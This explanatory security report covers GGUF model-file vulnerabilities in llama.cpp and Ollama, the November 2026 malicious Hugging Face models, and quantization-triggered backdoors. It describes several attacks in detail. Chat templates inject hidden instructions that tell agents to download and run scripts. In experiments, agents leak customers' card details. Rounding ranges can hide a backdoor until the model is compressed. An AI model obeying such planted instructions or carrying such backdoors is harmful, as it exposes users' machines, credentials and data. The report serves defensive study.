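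Nearly every llama.cpp user depends on the GGUF reader, but an attacker must get each victim to open a malicious file. An attacker would have the best chance of reaching many people by tampering with a popular model or taking over the account of someone who publishes popular GGUF conversions, since users would then download the malicious file themselves. A user of a shared server might also be able to make it load a malicious file by choosing which model it runs.

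The project's documentation calls the RPC component "fragile and insecure", and its security policy tells users to keep it off untrusted networks. Faisal reports that this was its third critical flaw in about five weeks.

### Testing and security reports

The llama.cpp project tests its code with fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many altered or random inputs and watches for crashes. Coverage reports show that much of this testing stopped early. In December 2025, a fuzzer meant to load models was blocked at the call to the function that reads GGUF files, according to *Fuzz introspector* (2025). By April 2026, according to *Fuzz introspector* (2026), the model-loading fuzzer had run only 5.53% of the functions it could in principle reach, while a fuzzer for chat templates had run 70.59% of its reachable functions.

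The total behind the 5.53% figure includes code for setting up a model after reading it, so the share of the GGUF reader that was tested may be higher. Better coverage might still have missed some flaws. The reader rejects a file unless each tensor begins where the previous one ends, so the demonstration file for CVE-2025-53630 needed a matching offset as well as two enormous sizes. Random changes would rarely produce that combination.

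Outside researchers found several of the flaws, but the project hasn't always acted on their reports. Tokarev and Itach began reporting flaws in July 2025, starting with an unchecked multiplication in the code that prepares batches of tokens. The maintainers closed that report without a fix in January 2026 and later did the same with one about the web server. VulnCheck eventually assigned CVE numbers to ten of the flaws. When Tokarev and Itach checked again on 1 June, five were still unpatched, including the two in the web server, which both have a severity score of 9.2. They published their own patches for all five.

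The security policy describes the maintainers as volunteers who work on a "reasonable-effort basis" and requires every report to include a working demonstration. A change merged on 11 January, *security* (ngxson, 2026), narrowed what the project counts as a vulnerability. The policy still covers both GGUF readers, but for the web server it excludes experimental features and flaws that only make the server unavailable. These rules help a small team deal with weak reports, including careless AI-generated ones, but they also make it easier to close a report about a real flaw.

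### Running the reader in a sandbox

The policy tells users to run untrusted models in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* similarly recommends that Chrome's developers use a tight sandbox for models that handle untrusted input.

Mozilla.ai's llamafile, which packages llama.cpp and a model as a single program, has its own sandbox. Its documentation page, *Security*, gives a bug in the GGUF parser as an example of a flaw whose damage the sandbox might limit. On Linux, once the server has started, the sandbox lets it answer incoming connections but not open new ones, change files or start other programs. An attacker who took control of the server would struggle to install malware or send stolen data to another computer. The server can still read any file that its user can read,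 unless the user turns on a further restriction.

llamafile's sandbox gives no protection on Windows or macOS, and the default mode, which combines a chat window and a server, runs without it. llamafile also turns the sandbox off whenever it uses a graphics card, because the card's drivers need access that the sandbox would block. According to the documentation, production servers usually run this way.

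## The 2026 memory leak in Ollama's GGUF conversion

Ollama builds on llama.cpp but also has its own GGUF code, written in Go. In February 2026, Ollama received two separate reports that this code could leak a server's memory to anyone able to send the server a malicious file. The report from the security company Cyera, which named the flaw Bleeding Llama, became CVE-2026-7482, and the one from the researcher Jeremy Brown became CVE-2026-5757.

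### How the leak worked

Ollama can create a model from an uploaded GGUF file and change the file's quantization at the same time. According to Cyera's technical report, Ollama expands each tensor to 32-bit numbers and then converts those to the type the user asked for. This saves its developers from writing a separate conversion for every pair of types.

The flaw was in the first step, where Ollama calculated how many numbers to convert by multiplying the tensor's dimensions as given in the file. Suppose a file declares a 1,000 by 1,000 tensor of 16-bit numbers. Those million numbers should take up 2,000,000 bytes, but the file ends after the tensor's first 2,000 bytes, which hold only 1,000 numbers.

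According to its source code from before the fix, Ollama tried to read 2,000,000 bytes from such a file and got 2,000. The Go function it used doesn't treat an early end of the file as an error, and Ollama never compared the two figures. It then converted a million numbers, 999,000 of them from the 1,998,000 bytes of memory after the tensor's data, and saved them all in the new model as if they were weights.

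Ollama's calculation was correct, since 1,000 times 1,000 is a million, but the file didn't contain that many numbers. Most of the flaws in llama.cpp's reader came instead from a calculation that wrapped round to a small number.

The attacker could get the new model off the server by using Ollama's function for uploading models to a registry and directing the upload to their own server. None of this required a password. Ordinary quantization would have ruined most of the stolen text by rounding it, but Cyera used a lossless conversion.

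### What an attacker could read

Cyera tested the flaw on a server where three people were using Llama 3.1 from their own machines. Cyera's file declared a million numbers but contained only a fraction of them. The resulting model included users' messages, system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model) and environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts). Environment variables often contain API keys, the passwords programs use to access online services. Some developers also connect coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code to Ollama, and the code and files the agent reads then pass through the same memory.

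The flaw exposed only the memory of Ollama's own process. Operating systems keep programs' memory separate, so an attacker couldn't read another program's data or a file on disk that Ollama hadn't loaded. The attacker also couldn't choose what was stored after the tensor. Cyera says the flaw can leak all of the process's memory, but a million 16-bit numbers take up only 2 MB. To read more, an attacker would have to declare a larger tensor or repeat the attack, and a read that runs outside the process's memory will crash Ollama.

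It is less clear why some descriptions say the flaw allows more than reading memory. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), a note from a US centre that passes reports of flaws to software makers, says that an attacker could also write to memory and perhaps take over the whole system. In the code, though, the function writes its result to the new model file. The official record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5757* (2026), likewise includes a CISA rating of no effect on data integrity.

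Leaked memory could still help with a second attack. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* notes that this type of weakness can reveal memory addresses. Those addresses would make it easier to run code through an overflow like those in llama.cpp.

CVE-2026-7482 has a severity score of 9.1 and CVE-2026-5757 a score of 7.5. The scores differ only because the risk of a crash is rated high for the first and nil for the second. Red Hat calls that risk limited in its written statement but still gives a score of 9.1. The lower score better fits the attack Cyera demonstrated, which left the server running.

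### Why Go didn't prevent it

Go normally prevents this kind of mistake. Programs handle blocks of data as slices, which record their own length, and Go stops a program that tries to read past the end of a slice. But Go's `unsafe` package lets programmers bypass these protections, for example to avoid copying a large amount of data.

Ollama's conversion function, `WriteTo`, handled tensors in two ways, and both had the flaw. If a tensor already contained 32-bit numbers, the function used `unsafe.Slice` to treat the raw bytes as a list of numbers. Go can't check the list length that the programmer supplies to `unsafe.Slice`, and Ollama supplied the count declared in the file. If a file declared a million numbers but contained only a thousand, Go's usual protection would have stopped only reads past the millionth.

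For other number types, Ollama called a conversion function in ggml, llama.cpp's C library, and passed it the address of the data and the declared count. In C, an address doesn't include the length of the data stored there, so the function converted as many numbers as the count specified.

Comparing the size of a tensor's data with the number of values declared for it before the conversion would have prevented the leak. llama-rs, a GGUF library written in Rust, does this in its conversion code and returns an error if a 32-bit tensor has fewer than four bytes for each declared value.

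### Whether the two CVEs are the same flaw

CERT/CC's note describes the route through `unsafe.Slice`, and Cyera's report describes the one through ggml. Cyera says that the function simply copies the data for 32-bit tensors, but in the code this route used the same unchecked count. The two routes are on neighbouring lines of the same function. CVE-2026-5757 and CVE-2026-7482 therefore almost certainly refer to the same missing check, which two researchers reached with different tensor types.

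No official record confirms this. GitHub's advisory *GHSA-X8QC-FGGM-MPQG* (2026), which links to the fix, lists CVE-2026-7482 as the only other identifier. When NewMaxx (2026) reviewed the evidence on 10 May in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, neither Ollama nor the two reporters had explained how the flaws were related.

The fix probably covers both routes. According to Cyera's advisory, the patched version compares the declared count with the actual amount of data before any conversion begins. CERT/CC recommended the same check.

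The leak has two CVE numbers, which has made it harder for users to tell whether they are safe. The CVE Program's record for CVE-2026-5757 lists 0.13.5 as the only affected version and doesn't list a fixed one. Version 0.13.5 may just be the one Brown tested. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-5757* shows that the US vulnerability database has interpreted the record as covering 0.13.5 and everything earlier. Someone running 0.16.3 would conclude that they were safe, but OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) lists that version as vulnerable.

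The missing fix information can also mislead people who have already updated. A Red Hat employee opened a ticket about CVE-2026-5757 for Fedora on 28 July, five months after the fix. The ticket, *CVE-2026-5757 ollama* (Sharma, 2026), still had the status "new" in mid-August and listed no fixed version. The safest reading of these records is that any version before 0.17.1 may be vulnerable and that 0.17.1 fixes both.

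### A fix that few people knew about

These dates come from Cyera, CERT/CC, Ollama's commit history and the two CVE records.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Cyera reports the flaw to Ollama |
| 9 February | CERT/CC notifies Ollama of Brown's report |
| 25 February | Ollama replies to Cyera and adds the fix, which becomes part of version 0.17.1 |
| 2 March | Cyera requests a CVE number from MITRE, which runs the CVE system |
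| 22 April | CERT/CC publishes its note and says that no patch is available |
| 28 April | Echo, another organisation that can assign CVE numbers, gives Cyera one |
| 4 May | The record for CVE-2026-7482 appears |
| 5 May | Cyera publishes its advisory |
| 26 June | The record for CVE-2026-5757 appears |

CERT/CC therefore told the public that no patch existed, eight weeks after Ollama had written one. It also said it had been unable to reach Ollama, which had replied to Cyera in February. Neither account explains why Ollama replied to Cyera but not to CERT/CC.

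CERT/CC could easily have missed the fix. Ollama's developers titled the change "ggml: ensure tensor size is valid" and didn't mention security in its description, and according to NewMaxx, the release notes for 0.17.1 didn't mention it either. Cyera says it warned Ollama on 26 February that users wouldn't know the update was urgent. HagiCode's *ollama* shows that Ollama had reached version 0.17.4 by the next day, so the release with the fix was one of several that week.

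Ollama's code is public, and this fix was described as a check on tensor sizes during quantization. An attacker who watched the code for such changes could have worked out the flaw up to ten weeks before Cyera's advisory, while many operators had no reason to update quickly. A quiet fix can still protect users who update automatically before attackers learn of the flaw.

Cyera's timeline includes an event on 29 February 2026, a date that didn't exist, and dates the CVE record's publication to 1 May, three days before the date in the record itself. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) shows that the number was reserved on 30 April rather than 28 April. These errors don't change the order of the main events.

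NewMaxx also describes two flaws in Ollama's Windows updater that the security company Striga and the Polish response team CERT Polska published in late April. The updater didn't check the digital signature on a new version, so an attacker who could tamper with the download could install a program that ran each time the user logged in. Ollama hadn't fixed this by 10 May, and NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn off automatic updates. Users who did so would have to install later security fixes by hand.

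### No confirmed attacks

Code for exploiting CVE-2026-7482 was public within hours or days of the advisory. Vulners' *PT-2026-36799* lists entries from 5 and 7 May. NewMaxx found no confirmed attacks by 10 May, and the flaw wasn't on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA had recorded no exploitation of CVE-2026-5757 as of 26 June, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-5757* still reported no evidence of any in early November.

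The risk of exploitation remains higher than for the llama.cpp flaws. Tenable's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), updated on 11 November, gives an estimated 7% chance that someone will try to exploit the Ollama flaw within 30 days, compared with less than 1% for the March flaw in llama.cpp's reader. Both estimates come from a statistical model called EPSS.

A lack of reports is weak evidence that no attacks occurred, because the attack doesn't crash the server or leave an error in its logs, according to NewMaxx. The only trace might be a network record of an upload to an unfamiliar address. NewMaxx and Cyera advise anyone who had a vulnerable server on the internet to assume its keys leaked and replace them.

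### What AI-assisted research found

CERT/CC says that Brown found the flaw through "AI-assisted vulnerability research" but doesn't name the AI system or say how much of the work it did. Cyera's report doesn't mention using AI.

The file containing the faulty function dates from 6 May 2025, according to Ollama's commit history. OSV marks every version of Ollama back to 0.0.1 as affected, but the oldest ones probably didn't have this code. The file had been public for about nine months when the two reports arrived, within about a week of each other. The timing could be a coincidence, but if AI tools were part of the reason, attackers with similar tools might well find a flaw at about the same time as the people who report it, which would make long delays before disclosure more dangerous.

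This flaw is also a good target for automated search. A tool only has to trace a number from the file to an unsafe operation and detect that nothing checks it first. Brown reported a mistake that is clearly in the code, whereas an AI agent's audit of llama.cpp three months later included a demonstration file that probably wouldn't have worked.

Programmers also use AI to repair loaders. In June 2026, pjdurden (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to write a proposed change to the GGUF loader in candle, Hugging Face's machine-learning library for Rust. Another programmer had already added a check on tensor sizes, but the calculation in that check could still overflow undetected. The proposed change replaces that calculation with one that detects overflow.

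### One format, separate code

OSV's *GO-2026-5748* (2026), an entry from the Go vulnerability database, lists only Ollama functions as affected. Someone who opened the same malicious file in llama.cpp or LM Studio was not exposed to this flaw, even though those programs read the same format.

The separation dates from May 2025, when Ollama's developers moved the decisions about quantizing a model into their own Go code. According to a comment in the new file, its rules for choosing each tensor's number type come from llama.cpp, and the code still uses ggml for the arithmetic. But the function that passed the unchecked count was Ollama's. The ggml function it called is also available to llama.cpp, where it is harmless as long as the calling code supplies the right count.

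Ollama's separate code kept this mistake from spreading, but its developers still repeated mistakes that others had made. NVD's *CVE-2026-65315 Detail* describes a later flaw in Ollama's GGUF metadata reader. The reader allocates memory based on lengths and counts in the file without checking them against the amount of file left, so a malicious file can crash the server. Databricks and Talos had already reported unchecked counts in llama.cpp's reader in early 2024.

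The format contributes to this because everyone who writes a GGUF loader has to remember the same size checks. Some will forget, so programs that share no code can be vulnerable to similar attacks. Each program would still have its own flaw, and an attacker would usually need to adapt the file to each one.

A user's risk from Bleeding Llama depended on their version of Ollama and on who could reach it over a network. The attacker supplied the GGUF file, so owners could not protect themselves by choosing their models carefully. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. This protected most people who used it privately, although another program on the same computer could still send it requests.

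Downloading and running a malicious GGUF model would have caused a leak only if the owner also converted it to another type in Ollama. The stolen data would then have stayed in the new file on their disk unless they published it. Most people download models that someone else has already quantized, so they have little reason to use this function.

In spring 2026, counts of Ollama servers on the internet ranged from about 25,000 to Cyera's 300,000. These counts are a poor guide to how many servers were at risk, because they include servers that had already updated and omit those on companies' internal networks. Cyera considers shared company assistants among the most exposed, because one server can hold the conversations of thousands of employees. An intruder who controlled a single employee's laptop might have been able to reach such a server.

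## The malicious GGUF files found on Hugging Face in November 2026

An attacker can use a GGUF file to harm its user without finding a bug in any loader. In late November 2026 Düzgün, writing for the security project Malspark, reported five models on Hugging Face that worked this way. Two carried a hidden Windows program, and all five had chat templates that gave the model instructions the user couldn't see. By 27 November the five models had 2,428 downloads.

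### What the scan covered

Düzgün scanned 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November and found GGUF files in 226,310 of them, or about 7%. Those files held 2.56 petabytes of weights. The scanner requested only the header and the end of each file, according to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), a Japanese summary of the findings. The scanner also analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. Düzgün then reviewed the suspicious results by hand and excluded research samples and repositories meant for security testing. That left five malicious repositories, about one in 45,000 of those with GGUF files. There could be others, since the scan finds only the patterns Düzgün thought to look for.

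The repository count also gives a better idea of how fast GGUF is growing. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey for the data-analysis company Splunk, counted 156,838 GGUF models on the hub in January 2026. If the two counts used similar definitions, the number rose by 44% in ten months. This suggests that much of the 464% growth The AI Wire reported came from relabelling older repositories.

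### A program hidden after the last tensor

An account called Mir2k appeared on 22 November and created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and were named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. The other two offered "uncensored" models, which refuse fewer requests than the originals.

Each of the two model files contained an 11.47 MB Windows program, added after the last tensor. Programs that load GGUF files ignore data after that point, so the models worked normally. The Windows program was also too small to notice. One of the models has 9 billion parameters and would take up about 5.4 GB at Q4_K_M, so the program would make the file about 0.2% larger. In one file, half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would have missed the program. In the other, compression removed the byte patterns that scanners use to recognise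 a program.

The program, named ollie, is a remote access trojan, a type of malware that lets someone else control the computer. It can steal passwords saved in browsers, target cryptocurrency wallets, and record keystrokes, the screen and the webcam. When the computer is idle, it mines cryptocurrency. Most of the program's size is a copy of the software for Tor, a network that hides the operator's location.

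Nothing in a GGUF file can start such a program, so the attacker needed the user to start it. Mir2k had uploaded both models with their original chat templates. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it replaced the templates twice on 26 November, about nine hours apart. The new templates added a system message in French that told the model to begin every reply with one line of PowerShell, Windows' command language. If the user ran that line, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. This avoided a download that might have alerted security software.

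Anyone who examined the templates before 26 November would have found nothing wrong. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attacker hiding a program in a GGUF file and adding the trigger days later.

### Instructions aimed at coding agents

The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on 21 and 22 November and promoted them to people who work in security. These files had no hidden program. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system directive telling any agent (a program that lets a model use tools) with access to PowerShell to download a script from a website and run it. Düzgün couldn't retrieve the script, so nobody knows what it did.

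This attack doesn't need the user to copy anything if the agent can run commands without the user's approval. But the model also has to follow the hidden instruction and call the tool correctly, which a model this small may often fail to do.

Neither campaign depended on a parsing flaw. A fully updated copy of llama.cpp would have loaded all five models, which were valid under GGUF's current rules. The template part of the method also works with safetensors models, whose templates come in a separate text file, but hiding a program after the weights doesn't work because the safetensors loader rejects unused bytes.

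### Why 2,428 downloads doesn't mean 2,428 victims

Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, although the article explains that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report, points out the mismatch and says the number of infected computers is unknown. Loading a model was not enough to cause an infection.

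| Account | Models | Downloads by 27 November | What else had to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | A Windows user runs the line at the top of the model's reply |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | An agent with PowerShell access follows the hidden instruction |

An attacker can also inflate the download count to make a model look popular. The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspicion that this happened with the fake OpenAI repository from May, which reached about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours.

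About half of Mir2k's 1,946 downloads by 27 November, and possibly fewer, also came before the account added the trigger. Those users have the trojan on their disks, but the model never prints the line that starts it. The five models had 1,502 downloads at the time of the scan on 26 November and 926 more by the next day, nearly all of them for Mir2k's two models. Mir2k's models therefore had about 1,020 downloads (52% of their total) at the time of the scan, though some of those may have come after the first template change earlier that day.

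By 28 November, total downloads of all five models had reached 2,807, according to Faisal. If Mir2k's models accounted for most of that increase too, more than half of their downloads came after the change. Some of the later downloads were probably by researchers who had read the report and wanted to examine the files.

### The takedown and the copy on Ollama

Hugging Face disabled all five repositories by 28 November for breaching its content policy. This stopped new downloads but could not remove the files from computers that already had them.

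It also had no effect on other hubs. On 29 November KIberblick found a copy of the timdedid model on Ollama's registry, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick could identify the copy without downloading it, because the SHA-256 checksum in Ollama's listing matched the one Düzgün had published for the malicious file. A SHA-256 checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and two different files practically never have the same one.

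The match shows that the file is the same, but not that the attack works in Ollama. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* explains that models in Ollama's registry typically come with a separate template written for the Go language. If Ollama used that template, it would ignore the malicious one inside the GGUF file. Faisal describes the trap as intact but doesn't report testing it.

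### Earlier experiments with poisoned templates

Researchers had warned about this kind of attack more than a year earlier. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) described a demonstration by the company Pillar Security with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. When users asked for a web page, the modified template added an instruction to include a malicious script, but it did nothing when they asked for a joke or a recipe.

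Fogel also found a way to hide the change from careful users. Hugging Face displayed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository, so an attacker could put a clean template in that file and a poisoned one in the popular Q4_K_M version. Hugging Face replied in June 2025 that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability, and that it would make no immediate changes. LM Studio, which loads templates without showing them, replied that users are responsible for choosing models they trust.

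Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. They tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered questions with the original and the modified template, both with and without a trigger phrase. Comparing these four conditions shows whether a change in the answers comes from the template, the phrase or the combination.

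In the first experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each condition, for a total of 36,000 answers. Average accuracy was 90% with the original template and no trigger. It changed by less than two percentage points when only the trigger or only the modified template was present, and fell to 15% when both were. The wrong answers were easy to believe. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model's answer was medicine instead of the priesthood.

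In the second experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to include an attacker's web address in its answer. Models did so in 90% of cases when told to make the address visible, 81% when told to hide it in the page's code, and 67% when told to encode it. The paper's abstract gives success rates above 80%, which is true of the first two but not the third. No model produced the address without the trigger.

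Fogel and colleagues then ran three of the models in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, another server program. Success rates in the other three programs differed from llama.cpp's by less than 5% on average. They conclude that using a variety of programs gives no protection, because each one applies the template before passing the text to the model. This distinguishes the attack from the memory errors in GGUF readers and makes it more plausible that the copy on Ollama's registry works. The attack still reaches only people who download that particular model, so its potential scale depends more on the model's popularity than on the format's.

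*BadTemplate*, a second paper from February 2026, describes a similar attack on chat models that sort text into categories. This attack also places the hidden instruction in the system prompt.

### How agents responded

Fogel and colleagues tested three models as agents, because wrong actions do more harm than wrong answers. The tests covered 3,868 runs across two standard sets of tasks. On AgentDojo, which includes banking, travel and office tasks, the poisoned template made GPT-OSS-20B carry out the attacker's goal in 69% of triggered runs and Mistral-8B in 61%. On Agent Security Bench, the figures were 34% and 83%. GPT-OSS-20B already chose the attacker's tool in 17% of normal runs on that set, so its 34% overstates the template's effect.

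Qwen3-8B did much better, with an attack success rate of 19% on AgentDojo. The paper argues that most of the failed attacks failed because the model either focused on the user's task while reasoning or ran out of room before it finished, not because of a safety feature. Users were still protected, at least under those settings. The result also complicates the paper's argument that better instruction-following makes models easier to exploit, since how a model reasons seems to matter too. All three agent models were larger than timdedid's, so these rates are weak evidence of how often that attack succeeded.

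The researchers also tested a web-browsing agent on a mock shop. The agent's template had a trigger that appeared naturally at the checkout. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual.

Several defences against hidden instructions had almost no effect, because they filter text that arrives from users, emails or web pages, and the template adds its text later. One defence cut Mistral-8B's rate from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks.

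### Searches for poisoned templates before November

Splunk's survey in January 2026 was one of the first attempts to check whether anyone was using this method. Hodgkinson's scanner read about the first 20 MB of each GGUF file, enough to extract the metadata. Removing duplicates and grouping similar entries left about 50 templates to inspect. None was malicious, and Hodgkinson called template poisoning a "plausible but currently unexploited risk".

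*Canary*, a 2026 study of 185,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face, reports 24 dangerous templates. Twenty contained code meant for the user's computer, which can run only if the program that processes the template is vulnerable. The other four manipulated the model's answers. One of these inserted a link and told the model not to mention the hidden instructions.

The three surveys may not contradict each other. The repository with the hidden link has "test" in its name, so it could be an experiment. Düzgün excluded experiments, while *Canary* apparently did not. Splunk's survey came first, and grouping similar entries could also have hidden a rare template. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in April, about 60 times as many as Hodgkinson inspected.

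### Flaws that let a template run code

The templates in the November attacks only added text. A different kind of attack uses the template to run code directly on the computer, but that requires a flaw in the software.

Most chat templates are written in Jinja, a small language with conditions and loops. Python programs usually process them with the Jinja2 library. In Jinja2's normal mode, a template can reach Python's internal objects and, through them, functions that run commands. Jinja2 also has a sandboxed mode that blocks this. Düzgün notes that C++ programs process templates in a restricted engine that doesn't use Python, so the usual attacks fail.

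The llama-cpp-python binding used the normal mode for templates from GGUF files. OSV's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024), published on 10 May 2024, explains that a crafted template could therefore run code. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2024-34359 llama-cpp-python* lists versions from 0.2.30 up to, but not including, 0.2.72 as vulnerable. It also gives an EPSS exploitation estimate of 59%, compared with 7% for the Ollama memory leak. The 20 code-running templates that *Canary* found suggest that at least some people have tried this. Later in May 2024, Hugging Face published its own study of the problem, *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024).

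Two years later, the same mistake turned up in SGLang. The flaw, CVE-2026-5760, is in the code that reranks search results by relevance. CERT/CC's *SGLang is vulnerable to remote code execution when rendering chat templates* traces it to a function that sets up Jinja2 without the sandbox. The researcher Stuart Beck reported the flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026).

An attack works only if an operator loads the attacker's model, the template contains a phrase that selects the vulnerable code, and someone sends a reranking request. The severity score of 9.8 doesn't account for the first condition. Under the scoring rules, a flaw can score that high only if the victim doesn't have to do anything.

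SGLang's maintainers did not respond to CERT/CC before it published its note on 20 April 2026. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), lists one revision of the code as affected. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists every version before 0.5.11, which implies that 0.5.11 contains a fix.

Turning on the sandbox would have prevented both flaws, but it would not have stopped Mir2k or timdedid, whose templates used only features that every template engine has to support.

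### Scanning files on the hub

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models, but none was designed for this threat. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned GGUF files to the site and later removed them. Hugging Face finished scanning one of them, a Phi-4 model, and raised no warnings. Antivirus engines and pickle scanners also missed the malicious files found in November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

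One reason is file size. KIberblick reports that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, which would exclude a 9-billion-parameter model even at 4 bits per parameter. A 4-bit version of timdedid's smaller model would be under the limit, at about 1 GB, but it contained no program for a virus scanner to find.

Specialised scanners can do better. Düzgün released one, gguf-radar, which checks templates and unused bytes and can rebuild a clean file without changing the weights. KIberblick had not tested it and advised reading its code first and running it in isolation, because the project was only two days old.

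Fogel and colleagues suggest scanning for templates that search the user's message for a particular phrase and then add a system instruction. This scan would have caught the poisoned models in their study, and the timdedid template fits the same pattern. Mir2k's template apparently had no trigger phrase, so catching it would take a different rule. An attacker who expects a scan can also disguise the pattern.

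Hubs also have to repeat their scans. A hub that checked Mir2k's templates only on upload would have passed them on 22 and 24 November and missed the change on the 26th.

### Rejecting bytes after the last tensor

A GGUF loader already has the end position of the last tensor, so it could reject any file that continues past that point. This check would have blocked both Mir2k models, and Local Model Watch reports that Düzgün calls for hubs and loaders to adopt it.

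It would not remove every hiding place. In laboratory tests, Düzgün also hid data in the padding that aligns tensors, after setting an unusually large alignment. Another method used quantized blocks whose scale is zero. The program multiplies every number in such a block by zero, so the numbers can be anything without affecting the model. Research on hiding malware in the weights themselves goes back to 2021.

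Instead of hiding a program in the file, an attacker could also make the victim's computer download one, as timdedid did, so refusing extra bytes would make attacks less convenient but not prevent them. It is still worth doing, because the check takes almost no effort and there is little reason for a model file to contain such bytes.

### Showing users the template

A chat template is readable text, so it is far easier to inspect than weights. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares the template in a GGUF file with the one the model's developer published. Their own modification added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds, so a reader could easily miss it without a comparison that makes the added lines obvious.

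Many template differences are harmless, though. Converters fix mistakes or adapt templates to other programs, and companies add their own instructions. Hodgkinson found that when the template displayed in a repository differed from the one in its file, the reason was generally innocent. If users were warned about every difference, they would soon start ignoring the warnings.

A list of approved templates, which Fogel recommended in 2025, may be more practical. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 repositories, an average of nearly 60 repositories per template. A hub could have people review the common templates and show a warning only for the rest. It would also need to display every file's template, not just the first file's.

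Users of llama.cpp and Ollama can already supply a reviewed template of their own instead of using the one embedded in the file. Doing so would have disabled both November campaigns, but few people who download a model for private use are likely to know about this option.

### Signatures and checksums

GGUF files circulate without digital signatures. A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. Signing could prevent a serious attack through the accounts of the best-known converters. Someone who stole the password to one of these accounts could upload a poisoned model but couldn't sign it without the converter's private key. This would help only if users' programs checked signatures.

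A signature doesn't show that the signer is honest. Mir2k could have signed its own files, and they would have passed the check. The developer's signature wouldn't help much either, because it would cover the original weights, not the GGUF file a third party made from them.

A checksum offers less because it can confirm which file arrived but not that the file is harmless. If an attacker publishes a malicious model along with its checksum, the two will match. Checksums are useful for finding other copies of a known malicious file, as KIberblick did on Ollama's registry, but a copy that differs by a single byte will have a different checksum.

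KIberblick recommends that teams record the checksum of a model they have examined and distribute only that file. A team that had done this with Mir2k's first upload would not have received the new template on 26 November, but it would still have had the trojan on its machines unless its review had covered the end of the file.

### Limiting what a model can do

Both campaigns depended on a person or an agent running a command. ThreatRoundup advises users not to run a command from a model unless they understand what the command does, and to keep agents with command access off computers that hold the users' real accounts. An agent in a disposable virtual machine could still have followed timdedid's instruction, but the script would have found few passwords or files to steal.

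This protection works even if every scanner misses the file, and it also helps against hidden instructions in emails and web pages. It is less effective against the quieter attacks in Fogel and colleagues' experiments, because a shopping agent needs the customer's card details and a model can give wrong answers without any permissions.

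## Attacks hidden in the quantization step

Harmful behaviour trained into a model's weights is much harder to spot than a poisoned chat template, and an attacker can make it appear only after somebody compresses the model. The full-precision (uncompressed) release then behaves well in tests, while the compressed version that people run at home inserts advertising or writes insecure code.

### How rounding can hide a change

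Quantization stores many different weights as the same number. Suppose a program compresses a block of four weights and chooses the scale so that the largest weight, 0.70, becomes 7. The scale is then 0.1, and the program stores any weight between 0.05 and 0.15 as 1.

An attacker who has trained a malicious model can change the other three weights without affecting what the program stores:

| | Malicious model | After the change | Stored number | Compressed weight |
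|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.70 | 0.70 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Second weight | 0.12 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Third weight | −0.33 | −0.34 | −3 | −0.3 |
| Fourth weight | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.53 | 0.38 | | 0.5 |

Suppose the model misbehaves whenever the four weights add up to more than 0.45. The malicious model's weights total 0.53, so it misbehaves. The change lowers the total to 0.38, so the full-precision model behaves well. But the weights still round to the same four numbers, which add up to 0.5, so the compressed model still misbehaves.

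In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) call it a validation–deployment gap when someone checks one version of a model and then runs a compressed version, assuming that compression makes no important difference.

### The first attack on language models

Attacks hidden in quantization are older than local chat models. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) describes an image classifier that becomes useless, or gains a backdoor, once a user quantizes it. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack to language models.

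The attacker first trains a model to misbehave, then calculates the range of values for each weight that round to the same stored number. Finally, the attacker trains the model on good examples to remove the bad behaviour, moving any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest edge. The largest weight in each block stays fixed because it sets the scale. To attack several quantization schemes at once, the attacker keeps each weight within the overlap of its ranges for those schemes.

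The experiments covered three simple schemes, LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, which Hugging Face's transformers library can apply while it loads a model. The main tests used five models with up to 7 billion parameters and had three goals:

- **Insecure code.** At full precision, 82.6% of the code from the poisoned StarCoder-3b had no detectable vulnerability, compared with 70.5% for the original model. With LLM.int8(), the figure fell to 2.8%.
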